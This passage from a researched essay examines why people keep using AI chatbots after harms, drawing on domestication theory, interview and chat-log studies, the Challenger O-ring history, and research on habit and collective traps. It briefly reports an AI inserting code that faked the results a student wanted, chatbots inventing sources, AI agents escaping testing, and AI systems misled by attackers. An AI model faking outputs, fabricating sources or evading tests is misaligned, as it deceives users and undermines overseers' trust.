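People may also keep using an AI that has failed them because they can change its output. In the 2015 experiments, people had to accept all of the model's predictions or none of them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users have far more control, since they can rephrase a question, ask for another draft or rewrite the answer themselves, so they often see a bad answer as something to fix instead of a reason to stop using the chatbot. This control helps users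 who can recognise a bad answer, but it may only make other users more comfortable with one.

None of these studies followed users, including those who quit, from their first weeks with a chatbot through a serious failure and afterward. It is therefore hard to know how much of the loyalty in the interviews developed through use and how much appears only because less forgiving users had already quit.

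## How does a technology become part of everyday life?

Rhonda and the other loyal users may have become harder to drive away as they built their days around a chatbot. *Domestication theory*, which compares a new product to a wild animal that people tame, describes how that kind of attachment forms. In *domestication*, users fit a technology into their homes, routines and identities, changing both it and themselves.

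Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley (1992) set out domestication theory in *Consuming Technologies*, as part of a project on how British families lived with televisions, telephones and computers. *Roger Silverstone's legacies* (Haddon, 2007) describes how other researchers used the theory. Merete Lie and Knut Sørensen, who edited a Norwegian collection in 1996, argued that people also domesticate technologies outside the home, and one of their contributors studied computer hackers. Sørensen later wrote about how Norway as a whole had domesticated the car. By 2005, when Berker, Hartmann and colleagues reassessed the theory in *Domestication of Media and Technology*, researchers had applied it to mobile phones, internet courses and small businesses.

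### The household's own values

Silverstone and colleagues called the household a *moral economy*. Its members earn, buy and share, as in any economy, but follow values that come from their own history and beliefs. A caterer, for example, does not charge her children for dinner. Makers and advertisers give a product a meaning before it enters the home, and the household then gives it another.

Televisions and computers are harder to absorb into a household than refrigerators because they also bring in programmes, messages and ideas from outside. Silverstone and colleagues thought this outside content could threaten what the sociologist Anthony Giddens called ontological security, roughly a person's confidence that the world is as it appears to be. Households respond by setting rules about who may use what, and when.

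The theory divides domestication into four overlapping phases: appropriation, objectification, incorporation and conversion. An invented household can illustrate them. Nina runs a small catering business from home and lives with her husband Paul and their 14-year-old son Oscar.

*Appropriation* is the process of bringing a technology into the household, including imagining how to use it and any arguments about whether to buy it. Nina wants a chatbot to write price quotes for clients. Paul has read about the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and does not want Oscar confiding in it. They agree to subscribe on the condition that Oscar uses it only for homework, so Paul's worry limits how Oscar uses the chatbot but does not stop them from buying it.

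*Objectification* is about where the technology goes. Nina keeps the chatbot on a laptop in the kitchen, where she can see what Oscar is asking. *The contribution of domestication research to in-home computing and media consumption* (Haddon, 2006) reviews studies in which parents put phones, televisions and computers in shared rooms for the same reason. A chatbot takes up no physical space, so *From Tutor to Confidant* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to cover learning how to talk to it and building up a stock of prompts. Nina has a long prompt that lists her prices, her suppliers and the tone she likes.

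In *incorporation*, the household fits the technology into its routine. Nina plans the week's menus with the chatbot on Sunday evenings, and Oscar uses it after dinner. Paul stops updating the spreadsheet he used to work out the cost of Nina's jobs.

In *conversion*, people make the technology part of how they present themselves to the outside world. Nina tells other caterers about her clever assistant but doesn't mention it to clients. Some of the home workers in Haddon's review displayed their office equipment to prove they really had jobs. Some middle-class families refused satellite dishes because the neighbours might think they watched television all day.

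### When the chatbot gets something wrong

Eight months later, the chatbot tells Nina that a sauce contains no nuts, and a guest has an allergic reaction. Nina is horrified. She decides to check every ingredient against the label from now on, but on Sunday she plans the menus with the chatbot as usual. She has treated the failure as a fault to repair, without reconsidering the decision she and Paul made when they subscribed.

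It is an inference that people who would hate to lose a technology will respond to its harms by working around them. The theory's founders did not claim this. The closest is Haddon's observation that people who have come to assume a technology will be there find it hard to imagine life without it. He compared them to people "locked in" to driving and noted that losing access can come as a shock, but he was writing about losing a phone line, not about a product injuring somebody.

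Another of the theorists' claims weakens that inference. Silverstone and colleagues wrote that when a computer entered the home, the household often changed the computer much more than the computer changed the household's routines. A family whose routines have hardly changed can get rid of the machine without much trouble. Nina's household is locked in only to the extent that it has changed, for example by letting Paul's spreadsheet fall eight months out of date.

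Such changes can raise the risk a user will tolerate. Under the rule from the first section, she leaves once p, her estimate of the chance of harm, is greater than (B − A + S)/L. Suppose that the chatbot's benefit, B, is 100 and that the loss from a harm, L, is 200. In the first week Nina can still write quotes herself and the spreadsheet is current, so her alternative, A, is worth 80 and her switching cost, S, is 0. Her threshold is (100 − 80 + 0)/200, or 0.10. Eight months later A has fallen to 60 and S has risen to 20, so the threshold is 0.30. If the allergic reaction convinces her that the risk is 0.20, she stays, although the same estimate would have made her cancel in the first week, when the chatbot was just as useful.

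People are even less likely to leave when they can repair the problem themselves. Suppose checking labels takes Nina time worth 5 and cuts the risk from 0.20 to 0.05. Staying and checking is then worth 100 − 5 − 10 = 85, compared with 60 for staying without checking and 40 for leaving. On these numbers she is right to stay and check, and the developer never learns about the problem with the sauce.

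Some harms would be harder to repair. If Paul found the chatbot encouraging Oscar to keep secrets from his parents, a better prompt would not satisfy him, because he agreed to the subscription on the understanding that this would not happen. The idea of a moral economy suggests that households will be quicker to stop using a technology that offends their values than one that works badly. This is also an inference, and parents may never see this kind of harm.

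### Thirty-six graduate students

The best evidence on whether AI users handle failures this way comes from Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. They interviewed 36 graduate students at an American research university for an hour each between May and September 2025. Fifteen were not native speakers of English. All but one of the 36 used chatbots or similar tools.

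The researchers describe continued use as a cycle. A failure makes the student aware of a risk, the student does something to reduce it (mitigation), and a justification makes the remaining risk tolerable until the next failure. The table gives some of the most common examples of each.

| Stage | What students described | Students (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Hallucinations | 35 |
| Risk | Relying on AI too much | 28 |
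| Risk | Losing skills or the ability to think for themselves | 20 |
| Mitigation | Setting boundaries on what they used AI for | 35 |
| Mitigation | Checking answers against other sources | 31 |
| Mitigation | Giving up AI for particular tasks | 22 |
| Justification | Keeping AI to suitable tasks | 33 |
| Justification | Saving time | 29 |
| Justification | Demands of the institution | 17 |

One doctoral student, P33, went through the cycle over about two years. At first P33 had ChatGPT write nearly all the code for statistical analyses, and eventually forgot how to set up a basic data table. Later, P33 spent two hours trying and failing to get the chatbot to do a complicated operation, then learned it from documentation and videos in thirty minutes. Soon afterwards, a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it, because the AI had inserted a function that generated the results P33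 was hoping to see.

P33 now looks for answers on programming forums and Google Scholar first and turns to the chatbot last. P33 relies on the chatbot much less because they noticed a harm and correctly blamed it on the product, but they still use it as a starting point for literature searches.

Another student, P27, stopped using AI to find research papers because it kept inventing them, and sorting the real from the fake took as long as searching by hand. P27 still used it for writing, with some embarrassment. Only one of the 36 students avoided AI altogether. Another 22 dropped it for some tasks but kept it for others, so their partial withdrawal would not show up in a count of users.

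A count of requests could also miss a change in behaviour caused by a harm. Suppose a student makes 40 requests a week, 10 of them for research papers. After finding a fake citation, she drops those 10 but asks for 10 more code fixes. The total is still 40, although she has rightly stopped using AI for research papers. Viana and colleagues did not measure how much students used AI, so it is unclear how often use grew for one task as it shrank for another. A developer would have to break its records down by task to find out.

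Students with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to volunteer for the study. In interviews, people can also report only the failures they noticed. P33's graph might have gone into a thesis unnoticed if it had looked slightly more plausible.

### Repairs in the chat logs

Chat records show behaviour that people may not remember in an interview. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates, covering December 2022 to January 2024. When an answer was wrong, students corrected it, rejected it and asked again, or pressured the chatbot to agree with them ("i said its A, so say that"). Some became more polite after an error. They rarely went on to doubt the system as a whole.

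Conversations that contained these repairs ran much longer than ordinary ones, which usually ended after a turn or two. Activity can therefore be a misleading sign of satisfaction. Suppose a student makes ten requests and each takes one message. If three of the answers are bad and those requests now take six messages each, the total rises from 10 to 25. A developer counting messages would see use rise by 150% because the product had got worse.

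Some students left without complaining. One was looking for recent young-adult fiction, and ChatGPT recommended a novel that did not exist, with a plot and a publication date. The student asked where to find it, was told to try bookshops or libraries, asked one unrelated question and stopped. Ammari and colleagues interpret such departures as a quiet loss of trust, but the student may have believed the answer and gone to look for the book. The log would be the same in either case, so neither researchers nor developers could tell from it which had happened.

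In their 2025 analysis of the same students, Ammari and colleagues reported that they often resumed working with ChatGPT after it apologised or corrected itself, but mostly gave up on the conversation when it kept making mistakes without acknowledging them. Like the interviews with daily users, the logs leave out people who had already quit.

A companion chatbot has a different place in its user's life because the routine of using it is a relationship. For *Wild dreams and small routines*, Depounti and Natale (2025) interviewed 20 women who used Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner. All of them logged in at least once a day. They took the bot along on everyday activities such as shopping and chores. Many entertained the idea that it had feelings or consciousness, but also said it was just a machine. Depounti and Natale argue that these beliefs did not conflict in practice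 and both helped the women make Replika part of ordinary life.

Users may also forgive a chatbot more easily if they see it as both software and a friend. They can blame a hurtful reply on a software fault one day and on a friend's bad mood the next, and neither explanation gives them much reason to leave. The Replika study did not test this, but 20 of the 36 graduate students described switching between similar views. One of them, P20, called the chatbot an untrustworthy "mathematical framework" and also felt obliged to thank it. The Replika study, too, probably included few people who had quit, since its participants were recruited from online fan communities.

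### A pet that keeps changing

Viana and colleagues object that domestication theory was developed around televisions and household appliances, which changed little once people got used to them. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and its developer can replace its model overnight. The researchers argue that users therefore never finish domesticating a chatbot.

Haddon and the Norwegian researchers treated domestication as a process that continues for years, as children grow up or people retire. In those cases, though, the changes were mostly in the household. A chatbot also changes, and an update can make a user's precautions obsolete. Nina has learned to check for nuts because the old model got nuts wrong. The new one may be reliable on nuts but wrong about how long cooked rice keeps. An update also gives her a reason to dismiss past harm, since she can tell herself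 that the company has probably fixed the problem.

A more serious weakness is that the theory describes much better than it predicts. After a harm, a researcher can say that a user who stays had domesticated the product and that one who leaves never quite had. Haddon (2011), in *Domestication analysis, objects of study, and the centrality of technologies*, says that the theory's concepts can serve as something like a checklist for researchers, and admits that many studies paid little attention to what technologies did to people's lives. Even the terms are inconsistent, since the article swaps the definitions of objectification and incorporation that Haddon gave in 2007.

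None of the studies here measured how many routines each person had built around a chatbot before a failure, then followed them all to see who stopped using it. That would be a proper test of the inference about repair. If the inference is right, people with more routines should stop less often after the same failure, even when they got equal benefit from the chatbot beforehand.

### Choice and pressure

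Viana and colleagues describe continued use as a form of compliance. They think the word "taming" understates how much pressure people are under, because it suggests that the user is in charge. One student, P11, said the job market was competitive, "so if you're not doing it, somebody else is." Nine of the 15 students who were not native English speakers said AI helped them compete in a system that rewards good English. One had no writing tutor, and another worried about being judged for the language in important emails.

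The researchers also ask why students would need such elaborate justifications if the benefits clearly outweighed the drawbacks. One answer is that the interviewers asked about failures, about growing reliance and how it felt, and about whether students told people they used AI. Most people would justify themselves when asked such questions, even if they had good reasons for using AI. Students may also feel they have to defend a useful tool because others disapprove of it, and 17 of the 36 mentioned stigma.

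"Coercion" is too strong a word for much of what the students described. Fewer than half cited institutional demands, and P33's lab had banned AI for writing and data entry, which helped P33 cut back. But pressure clearly kept some students using a tool they had doubts about, and researchers using a theory centred on households can easily overlook pressure from employers and competitors. The theory is better suited to examining power inside the home, such as Nina's power to decide whether to keep the chatbot, although Oscar and her clients' guests bear some of the risk.

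Companies and teachers can also influence how people tame a technology. For *Taming AI*, Schjøtt and Schaetz (2026) sat in on an eight-week online course that taught journalists from small newsrooms to use AI. A London School of Economics project ran the course with support from Google. One of its six weekly themes was risks and concerns, and the last was how to put an idea into practice. Schjøtt and Schaetz conclude that the course unintentionally made AI seem inevitable in journalism. A journalist who learns about AI's risks in this setting is learning to manage them, much as Paul's fears turned into a rule about homework.

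### Staying out and getting out

Many people never domesticate a particular technology. In the studies Haddon reviewed in 2006, some older people in 1990s Britain felt that new devices were not meant for their generation. Poor single parents often didn't consider buying a computer, and others wanted the internet but knew nobody who could help them use it. Harm played little part in these decisions. It also played little part for the many Americans who told Pew they weren't interested in chatbots.

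If domestication makes people less likely to give up a technology, publicity about a harm should most affect people who have not yet started using it. They have no routines to rebuild, and their old way of doing things still works. The surveys of AI use can't confirm this because they did not record who had been put off using AI.

People also give up technologies they have domesticated, sometimes because they no longer need them. P20 used a chatbot to prepare for conversations in English, such as opening a bank account, and relied on it less for this as their English improved. By contrast, another student, P4, used to be confident writing in English but had begun checking their writing with ChatGPT.

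## How does a known danger come to be treated as normal?

The graduate students in the last section each found reasons to live with AI's failures, but tolerance of a risk can also spread through an organisation or a generation. *Normalization* happens when people come to see a practice they once thought risky or improper as ordinary. Researchers have used the word in three ways. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *normalization of deviance* happens when an organisation redefines a known departure from safe practice as acceptable because no disaster has followed. The *normalisation thesis* about recreational drugs describes a society in which illegal drug use becomes common and people who don't use drugs stop objecting to it. *Normalization process theory* describes the work people do to make a new practice routine, whether or not it is dangerous.

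### The O-rings

Vaughan developed her idea by studying the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Each consisted of several segments, and a pair of rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. The second ring was a backup for the first. On *Challenger*, gas escaped through one of these joints.

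According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, originally expected hot gas to touch the rings. The designers had expected the metal parts of the joint to press together under pressure, but a test in 1977 showed that they bent away from each other. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol fitted larger rings and thicker shims, and in 1980 NASA judged the joint safe.

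On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring. Managers did not mention this at the top-level review before the next flight, and the rings came back from that flight undamaged. In December 1982 NASA accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver. Several of them still believed the second ring would work in most cases.

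O-rings eroded in two joints on the tenth shuttle flight, in February 1984. By then Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and laboratory tests had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of less than 6%. NASA approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", so damage that nobody had expected was now officially acceptable within a limit.

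In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Gas got past the first ring in several joints, and for the first time heat reached a second ring. Thiokol told NASA that cold made this more likely but called the condition "not desirable but... acceptable". On a flight that April, a ring in one of the nozzle joints never sealed. Gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and eroded the backup ring as well. NASA imposed a "launch constraint", but its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it before every later flight. He reasoned that a weak leak test had let a faulty ring through and that testing at higher pressure would catch any others.

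Both organisations knew that the stronger test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which let hot gas through. Only one of the first nine flights had damaged a ring in the joints between segments. After NASA raised the test pressure in those joints, more than half of flights did.

The night before *Challenger*'s launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. The shuttle launched with its joints at about 31°F. The managers had looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings, leaving out the undamaged flights, and had seen no pattern. The Commission found damage on all four earlier launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that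 the four coldest launches would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

Each uneventful flight weakened the case for stopping because it changed the standard for judging the next one. *Normalization of deviance*, a LessWrong forum post summarizing Vaughan's account, lists five steps that NASA repeated: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement of it, a review of the evidence, an official decision to accept the risk, and a launch. At the next sign of danger, reviewers compared the damage with what they had accepted last time rather than with the original standard of no damage. An engineer who wanted to stop flying in 1985 had to explain why erosion that was acceptable in 1984 was no longer acceptable.

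### What 24 safe flights could prove

The space shuttle had flown successfully 24 times before the *Challenger* accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, wrote that officials took such successes as evidence of safety. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed. Feynman thought that special care might reduce the failure rate to a little below 1 in 100 per rocket. The shuttle used two of these rockets, so the chance that at least one would fail was about 1 in 50 per flight.

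If the chance of disaster is 1 in 50 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (49/50)²⁴, or about 62%. Other risks give these results:

| Chance of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

A perfect record was therefore the most likely outcome even if the shuttle was 2,000 times more dangerous than management believed. Suppose an official had thought there was a 20% chance that management was right and an 80% chance that the true risk was 1 in 50. The 24 safe flights should have raised the official's confidence in management's estimate only from 20% to 29%. At a risk of 1 in 50, the chance of an unbroken run of safe flights falls below 5% only after about 150 flights.

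The record was also worse than a count of safe landings suggests. Gas had eroded one ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, which means the design has failed even though the bridge still stands. The 24 flights also could not show how the rings would behave at 31°F, because none had launched in such cold.

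### Following the rules

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes choosing *Challenger* as a case of misconduct, then finding after years of studying NASA's records that actions she had taken for rule-breaking followed the rules. A waiver, for example, was a signed record that engineers had done an extra review. She rejected Feynman's comparison of NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. The words "acceptable risk" appeared in the paperwork for parts all over the shuttle, because NASA assumed that an experimental vehicle would always carry some danger. The engineers who opposed the last launch had prepared the analyses that justified the earlier ones.

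She explained their confidence partly by the order in which evidence arrived. Warning signs were mixed when several undamaged flights followed a damaged one, and weak when the cause seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage was frequent, people saw it as routine. Higher levels of the hierarchy also received less of the bad news, which she called *structural secrecy*. Engineers at the lowest level of review argued for a whole day over thick packets of charts, but the top level got two pages and ten minutes. Budget cuts and a crowded schedule made compromise between safety and cost seem like ordinary engineering.

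Vaughan thought hindsight had misled the Commission. Of the fifteen working engineers who discussed the launch the night before, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed it to testify. But her account may make the engineers seem too comfortable with the danger, which never became normal to some of those closest to the rings. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who objected most strongly, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Vaughan pointed out that "catastrophe", the alarming word in his memo of July 1985, was a standard NASA category covering more than 700 parts. But Boisjoly also wrote in that memo of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, and a colleague opened a report that October with "HELP!"

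### A habit that others accept

In the normalisation thesis about drugs, by contrast, people can go on believing that something is dangerous. The British researchers Howard Parker, Judith Aldridge, Fiona Measham and others followed several hundred young people in north-west England through the 1990s, trying to explain why so many otherwise conventional teenagers had tried drugs. Parker, Williams and Aldridge (2002), in *The Normalization of 'Sensible' Recreational Drug Use*, traced 465 of them as young adults and set out five criteria for normalization:

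- Drugs are easy to get.
- Many people try them.
- Many people use them regularly.
- People accept "sensible" use, especially those who don't use drugs themselves.
- The wider culture accommodates it, for example in television and comedy.

Drug use could become accepted while regular users remained a minority. Parker and colleagues estimated that perhaps 20–25% of young adults used drugs regularly, mostly cannabis. Acceptance did not extend to heroin and crack cocaine, which users and abstainers both condemned. A drug could also lose acceptance, as cigarettes were doing.

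The main dispute was about non-users' attitudes. In *Definitely, maybe not*, Shiner and Newburn (1997) agreed that more young people were trying drugs but found little evidence that they accepted drug use as normal. Parker and colleagues replied that the critics had interviewed very few people, many of them at an anti-drugs workshop. The argument continued until Measham and Shiner (2009), two of the main opponents, reassessed it together in *The legacy of 'normalisation'*.

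Chatbot use in the United States may be common without being accepted. It easily meets the first three criteria, but the fourth is doubtful, given the worry in national polls and the stigma that many of the graduate students mentioned. A good test would be to ask people who avoid chatbots what they think of a friend who uses one to write emails, and of one who uses it as a therapist. They might accept one use and condemn the other, as with cannabis and heroin.

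If acceptance does spread to non-users, people harmed by a chatbot may hear fewer voices telling them to stop.

### The work of making something routine

Normalization process theory came from research on health care, where promising innovations often fail to catch on. Carl May, Tracy Finch and colleagues developed it in the 2000s and identified four kinds of work that make a practice routine. In a hypothetical clinic that starts using AI to draft letters to patients, the staff have to understand what the tool is for (*coherence*). Somebody has to persuade the doctors to commit to it (*cognitive participation*). Receptionists and doctors have to fit it into their jobs and agree on who checks the drafts (*collective action*). Finally, everyone has to judge how well it is working (*reflexive monitoring*).

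All of this can happen whether or not the letters are accurate. If the clinic measures only the time saved, its monitoring will strengthen the routine even while wrong doses reach patients. A safety measure needs the same four kinds of work, so a rule that a doctor must read every draft can fade if nobody makes time for it. Unlike NASA, which overlooked the warnings it had, the clinic may never have collected any. *living above the algorithm* (2026), a review of research on AI and ethics, similarly argues that some of AI's ethical effects arise after adoption, as routine makes moral questions harder to see.

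### Are AI companies repeating NASA's mistake?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the companies building AI are prone to the same drift as NASA. It compares the *Challenger* disaster with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2018 and 2019 Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and identifies four mechanisms in these accidents that also appear in AI development.

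Four mechanisms can lead people to treat a known danger as normal. *Production pressure* comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China. *False assurance from prior success* arises when a company releases a model without disaster and takes this as proof that both the model and its safety tests were good. *Structural secrecy* means that safety researchers' concerns don't reach the people who decide on releases. The fourth mechanism is the *erosion of independent oversight*. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and AI companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

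The evidence for the fourth mechanism is the easiest to check, because companies publish their safety policies. There is less evidence for structural secrecy. Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 official interviews, whereas Barkett and colleagues rely mostly on published research and public statements by departing employees. They acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with normalization but does not prove it, and that AI companies know far more about this kind of risk than NASA did.

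They also cite one of the 2026 escapes from testing, involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI published a report on it, which one would not expect under structural secrecy. But NASA recorded its damaged rings too. A sign of drift would be a later safety standard that treated such escapes as expected and set a limit on how many were acceptable.

Businesses that use AI may also come to treat a known danger as normal. The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued this in a December 2025 essay, which Willison quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Rehberger observed that companies let AI systems take consequential actions even though the systems do not reliably follow instructions, especially when someone is trying to mislead them. Usually nothing goes wrong, and the companies relax or drop human checks because "it worked last time".

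A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety from deliberate attacks than it was of the shuttle's safety. The calculation for the 24 flights was based on the assumption that every flight ran the same risk. An attacker can wait until a system controls something worth stealing, so a year without an attack may mean only that nobody has tried.

For ordinary mistakes, "it worked last time" can be a good argument. If an AI got one invoice in 50 wrong, the chance of checking 300 invoices and finding no errors would be about 0.2%. A company that finds no errors in 300 invoices has good reason to check fewer, provided someone actually checked them all and the next ones are similar. But the company has learned much less about a mistake that happens once in 10,000 invoices and bankrupts a supplier.

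### Drift or learning?

Greater tolerance of a fault can therefore be a sensible response to experience. An organisation that becomes more relaxed as failures become rarer may be learning, but if failures are becoming more common, it is probably drifting. The shuttle's main engines failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, and Feynman noted that 13 of those failures came in the first half. Engineers had been finding faults and fixing them. By contrast, NASA kept flying as damage to the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters grew more common. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 88% as the pressure of the leak test went up.

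Barkett and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies. If a company is learning, its safety policies should change after new information about safety. If it is drifting, the policies should become more permissive after competitive events, such as a rival's new model. Frequent competitive events make this test hard to apply. If rivals release an important model every month, every policy change will fall within about two weeks of a release. Researchers would also need to see the reasons the company gave internally for the changes.

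Another objection is that researchers study normalization where it ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which the investigators did because people had died or a reactor had partly melted. The researchers accept that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure.

Accepting a known fault did not always lead to disaster at NASA. Cracks appeared in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines, and Feynman found that NASA had loosened its rules until only a completely broken blade counted as a failure. Yet the engines worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight, and engineers may already have found a fix for the cracks. NASA also often delayed launches for safety, including once for two months at the request of the same booster engineers who later opposed the *Challenger* launch. But in 2003 the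 shuttle *Columbia* broke apart after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing, and the investigators' findings were similar to those on *Challenger*.

### From organisations to users

Findings about NASA may not apply to somebody using a chatbot at home, because she has no review board, no written limit on errors and no layers of management between her and news of a problem. She may also suffer the harm herself, whereas the managers who approved *Challenger*'s launch were not on board. The studies of drug use and domestication are closer to her situation.

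Individuals can also draw false assurance from past success. Someone who checks every answer in her first month with a chatbot may check one in three by the sixth month and one in ten by the twelfth, cutting back each time because nothing has gone wrong. If she has also stopped looking for errors, her clean record is even weaker evidence of safety than NASA's, because NASA inspected the rings after each flight. She is also unlikely to notice how much less she checks, because she never recorded how often she checked at the start.

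A developer's standards affect what happens when a user complains. Suppose a developer investigates only if complaints about harmful advice rise by more than 25% from one quarter to the next. Complaints that grow by 10% every quarter will more than double in two years without triggering an investigation. If the developer compared each quarter with the first one instead, it would start investigating after nine months.

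## Why do people keep using products they would rather give up?

People can go on using a product without accepting its harms. A student may scroll through TikTok every night, regret it the next morning and wish that nobody on campus had the app. She may stay because she struggles to control the habit, fears being the only one to leave, or thinks leaving would achieve nothing. Other users stay because they are attached to something they can't take with them.

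### Habit and self-control

Economists who study addiction look for habit formation, where using a product today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use a product more than they would have chosen in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured both in about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram adverts. The study recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

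For three weeks, the researchers paid randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. These participants spent 56 fewer minutes a day on the apps than the control group, a drop of 39%. After the payments stopped, they still spent 19 fewer minutes a day for the next three weeks and 12 fewer for the three weeks after that, because cutting back had weakened the habit.

Another randomly selected group received a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Nobody had to use it, and most people who reached a limit could not immediately override it. Still, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the final weeks, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People have little reason to pay for a restriction on themselves unless they expect to be tempted.

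The researchers then built a model in which past use makes the apps more appealing and temptation makes people use them more than they planned. They assumed that the limits had removed temptation completely, which implies that temptation directly adds 22 minutes of use a day. But using the apps less also weakens the habit, which reduces use further. With both effects included, self-control problems accounted for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

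A rough calculation, not from the study, shows why the figure about doubles. The 56-minute cut led to later cuts of 19 and 12 minutes. If these after-effects kept shrinking at the same rate, they would eventually add up to about 52 minutes, nearly as much as the original cut. For someone who cut her use by 22 minutes in every period, after-effects in the same proportion would eventually bring the total reduction to about 42 minutes.

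People vary widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Most participants had reason to use social media less, but only some had reason to quit. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the benefit to users from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

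The participants were volunteers and not typical of American adults, although adjusting for that made the estimated effect larger. The experiment also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people were spending more time on screens.

Someone with a self-control problem can notice a harm, blame the product, resolve to cut down and then carry on as before. In one study, participants underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even after the researchers reminded them of their recent use. Surveys of whether people intend to use AI less may therefore overstate how much they will cut back.

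It is unclear how much AI use reflects a self-control problem. Many users in Rainie and Anderson's survey felt overly dependent on AI, but an accountant can depend on a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas without being tempted to use it more than intended. Self-control problems are more likely in late-night conversations with companion chatbots, and researchers could look for them by offering users a time limit.

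### Collective traps

A *collective trap* is a situation in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that nobody used it. Sales figures can't reveal such a trap, because each customer decides whether to use the product when everyone else already does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues addressed this problem by asking more than 1,000 US college students about two scenarios.

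They first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then repeated the question but said that the other participants at the university would also be asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked students how much they would value having every participant at the university deactivate, including themselves. Students could ask for money or offer to pay. As in the experiment with the AI diagram tool, a randomly drawn price gave them a reason to answer truthfully.

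Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give the average answers from people who used each platform:

| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person answering | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The person answering, and some of the others | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Every participant on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

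Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average TikTok user is $24 worse off when everyone uses it, herself included. If she quits alone, she loses another $55, which leaves her $79 worse off. She therefore stays, and a company that knew only about the $55 would conclude that she valued the product highly. In the rule from the first section, other people's use has lowered A, the value of her best alternative.

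Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, cited by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. People who didn't use the platforms would have paid even more than users to get rid of them. A maps app, which has no social side, served as a check, and only 5% of students preferred a world without it.

The evidence for Instagram is mixed. Only 46% of its users put a negative value on it in the campus experiment, so the average of $6 reflects a minority who felt strongly. Yet 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without it. The pattern was reversed for TikTok, with 60% of users putting a negative value on it but only 33% wanting a world without it. A month's break for one campus may have seemed very different from abolishing the app. All the participants were students, and some of the researchers have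 founded a company that organises group breaks from social media, so they have a stake in the idea that people want such breaks.

A trap also lets a company win users by making life worse for people who stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok doesn't let people without an account see the comments on videos.

### Resignation

Some people dislike what a product does but see no way to avoid it. The communication researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow called this *digital resignation* in a 2019 article about data collection. They described people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. In a national survey they published with Michael Hennessy in 2015, 58% of Americans surveyed wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little.

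People who knew more about how marketers use personal data were more likely to be resigned. Publicity about a harm could therefore inform users without making them more likely to stop using the product, although the survey can't show that knowledge caused the resignation.

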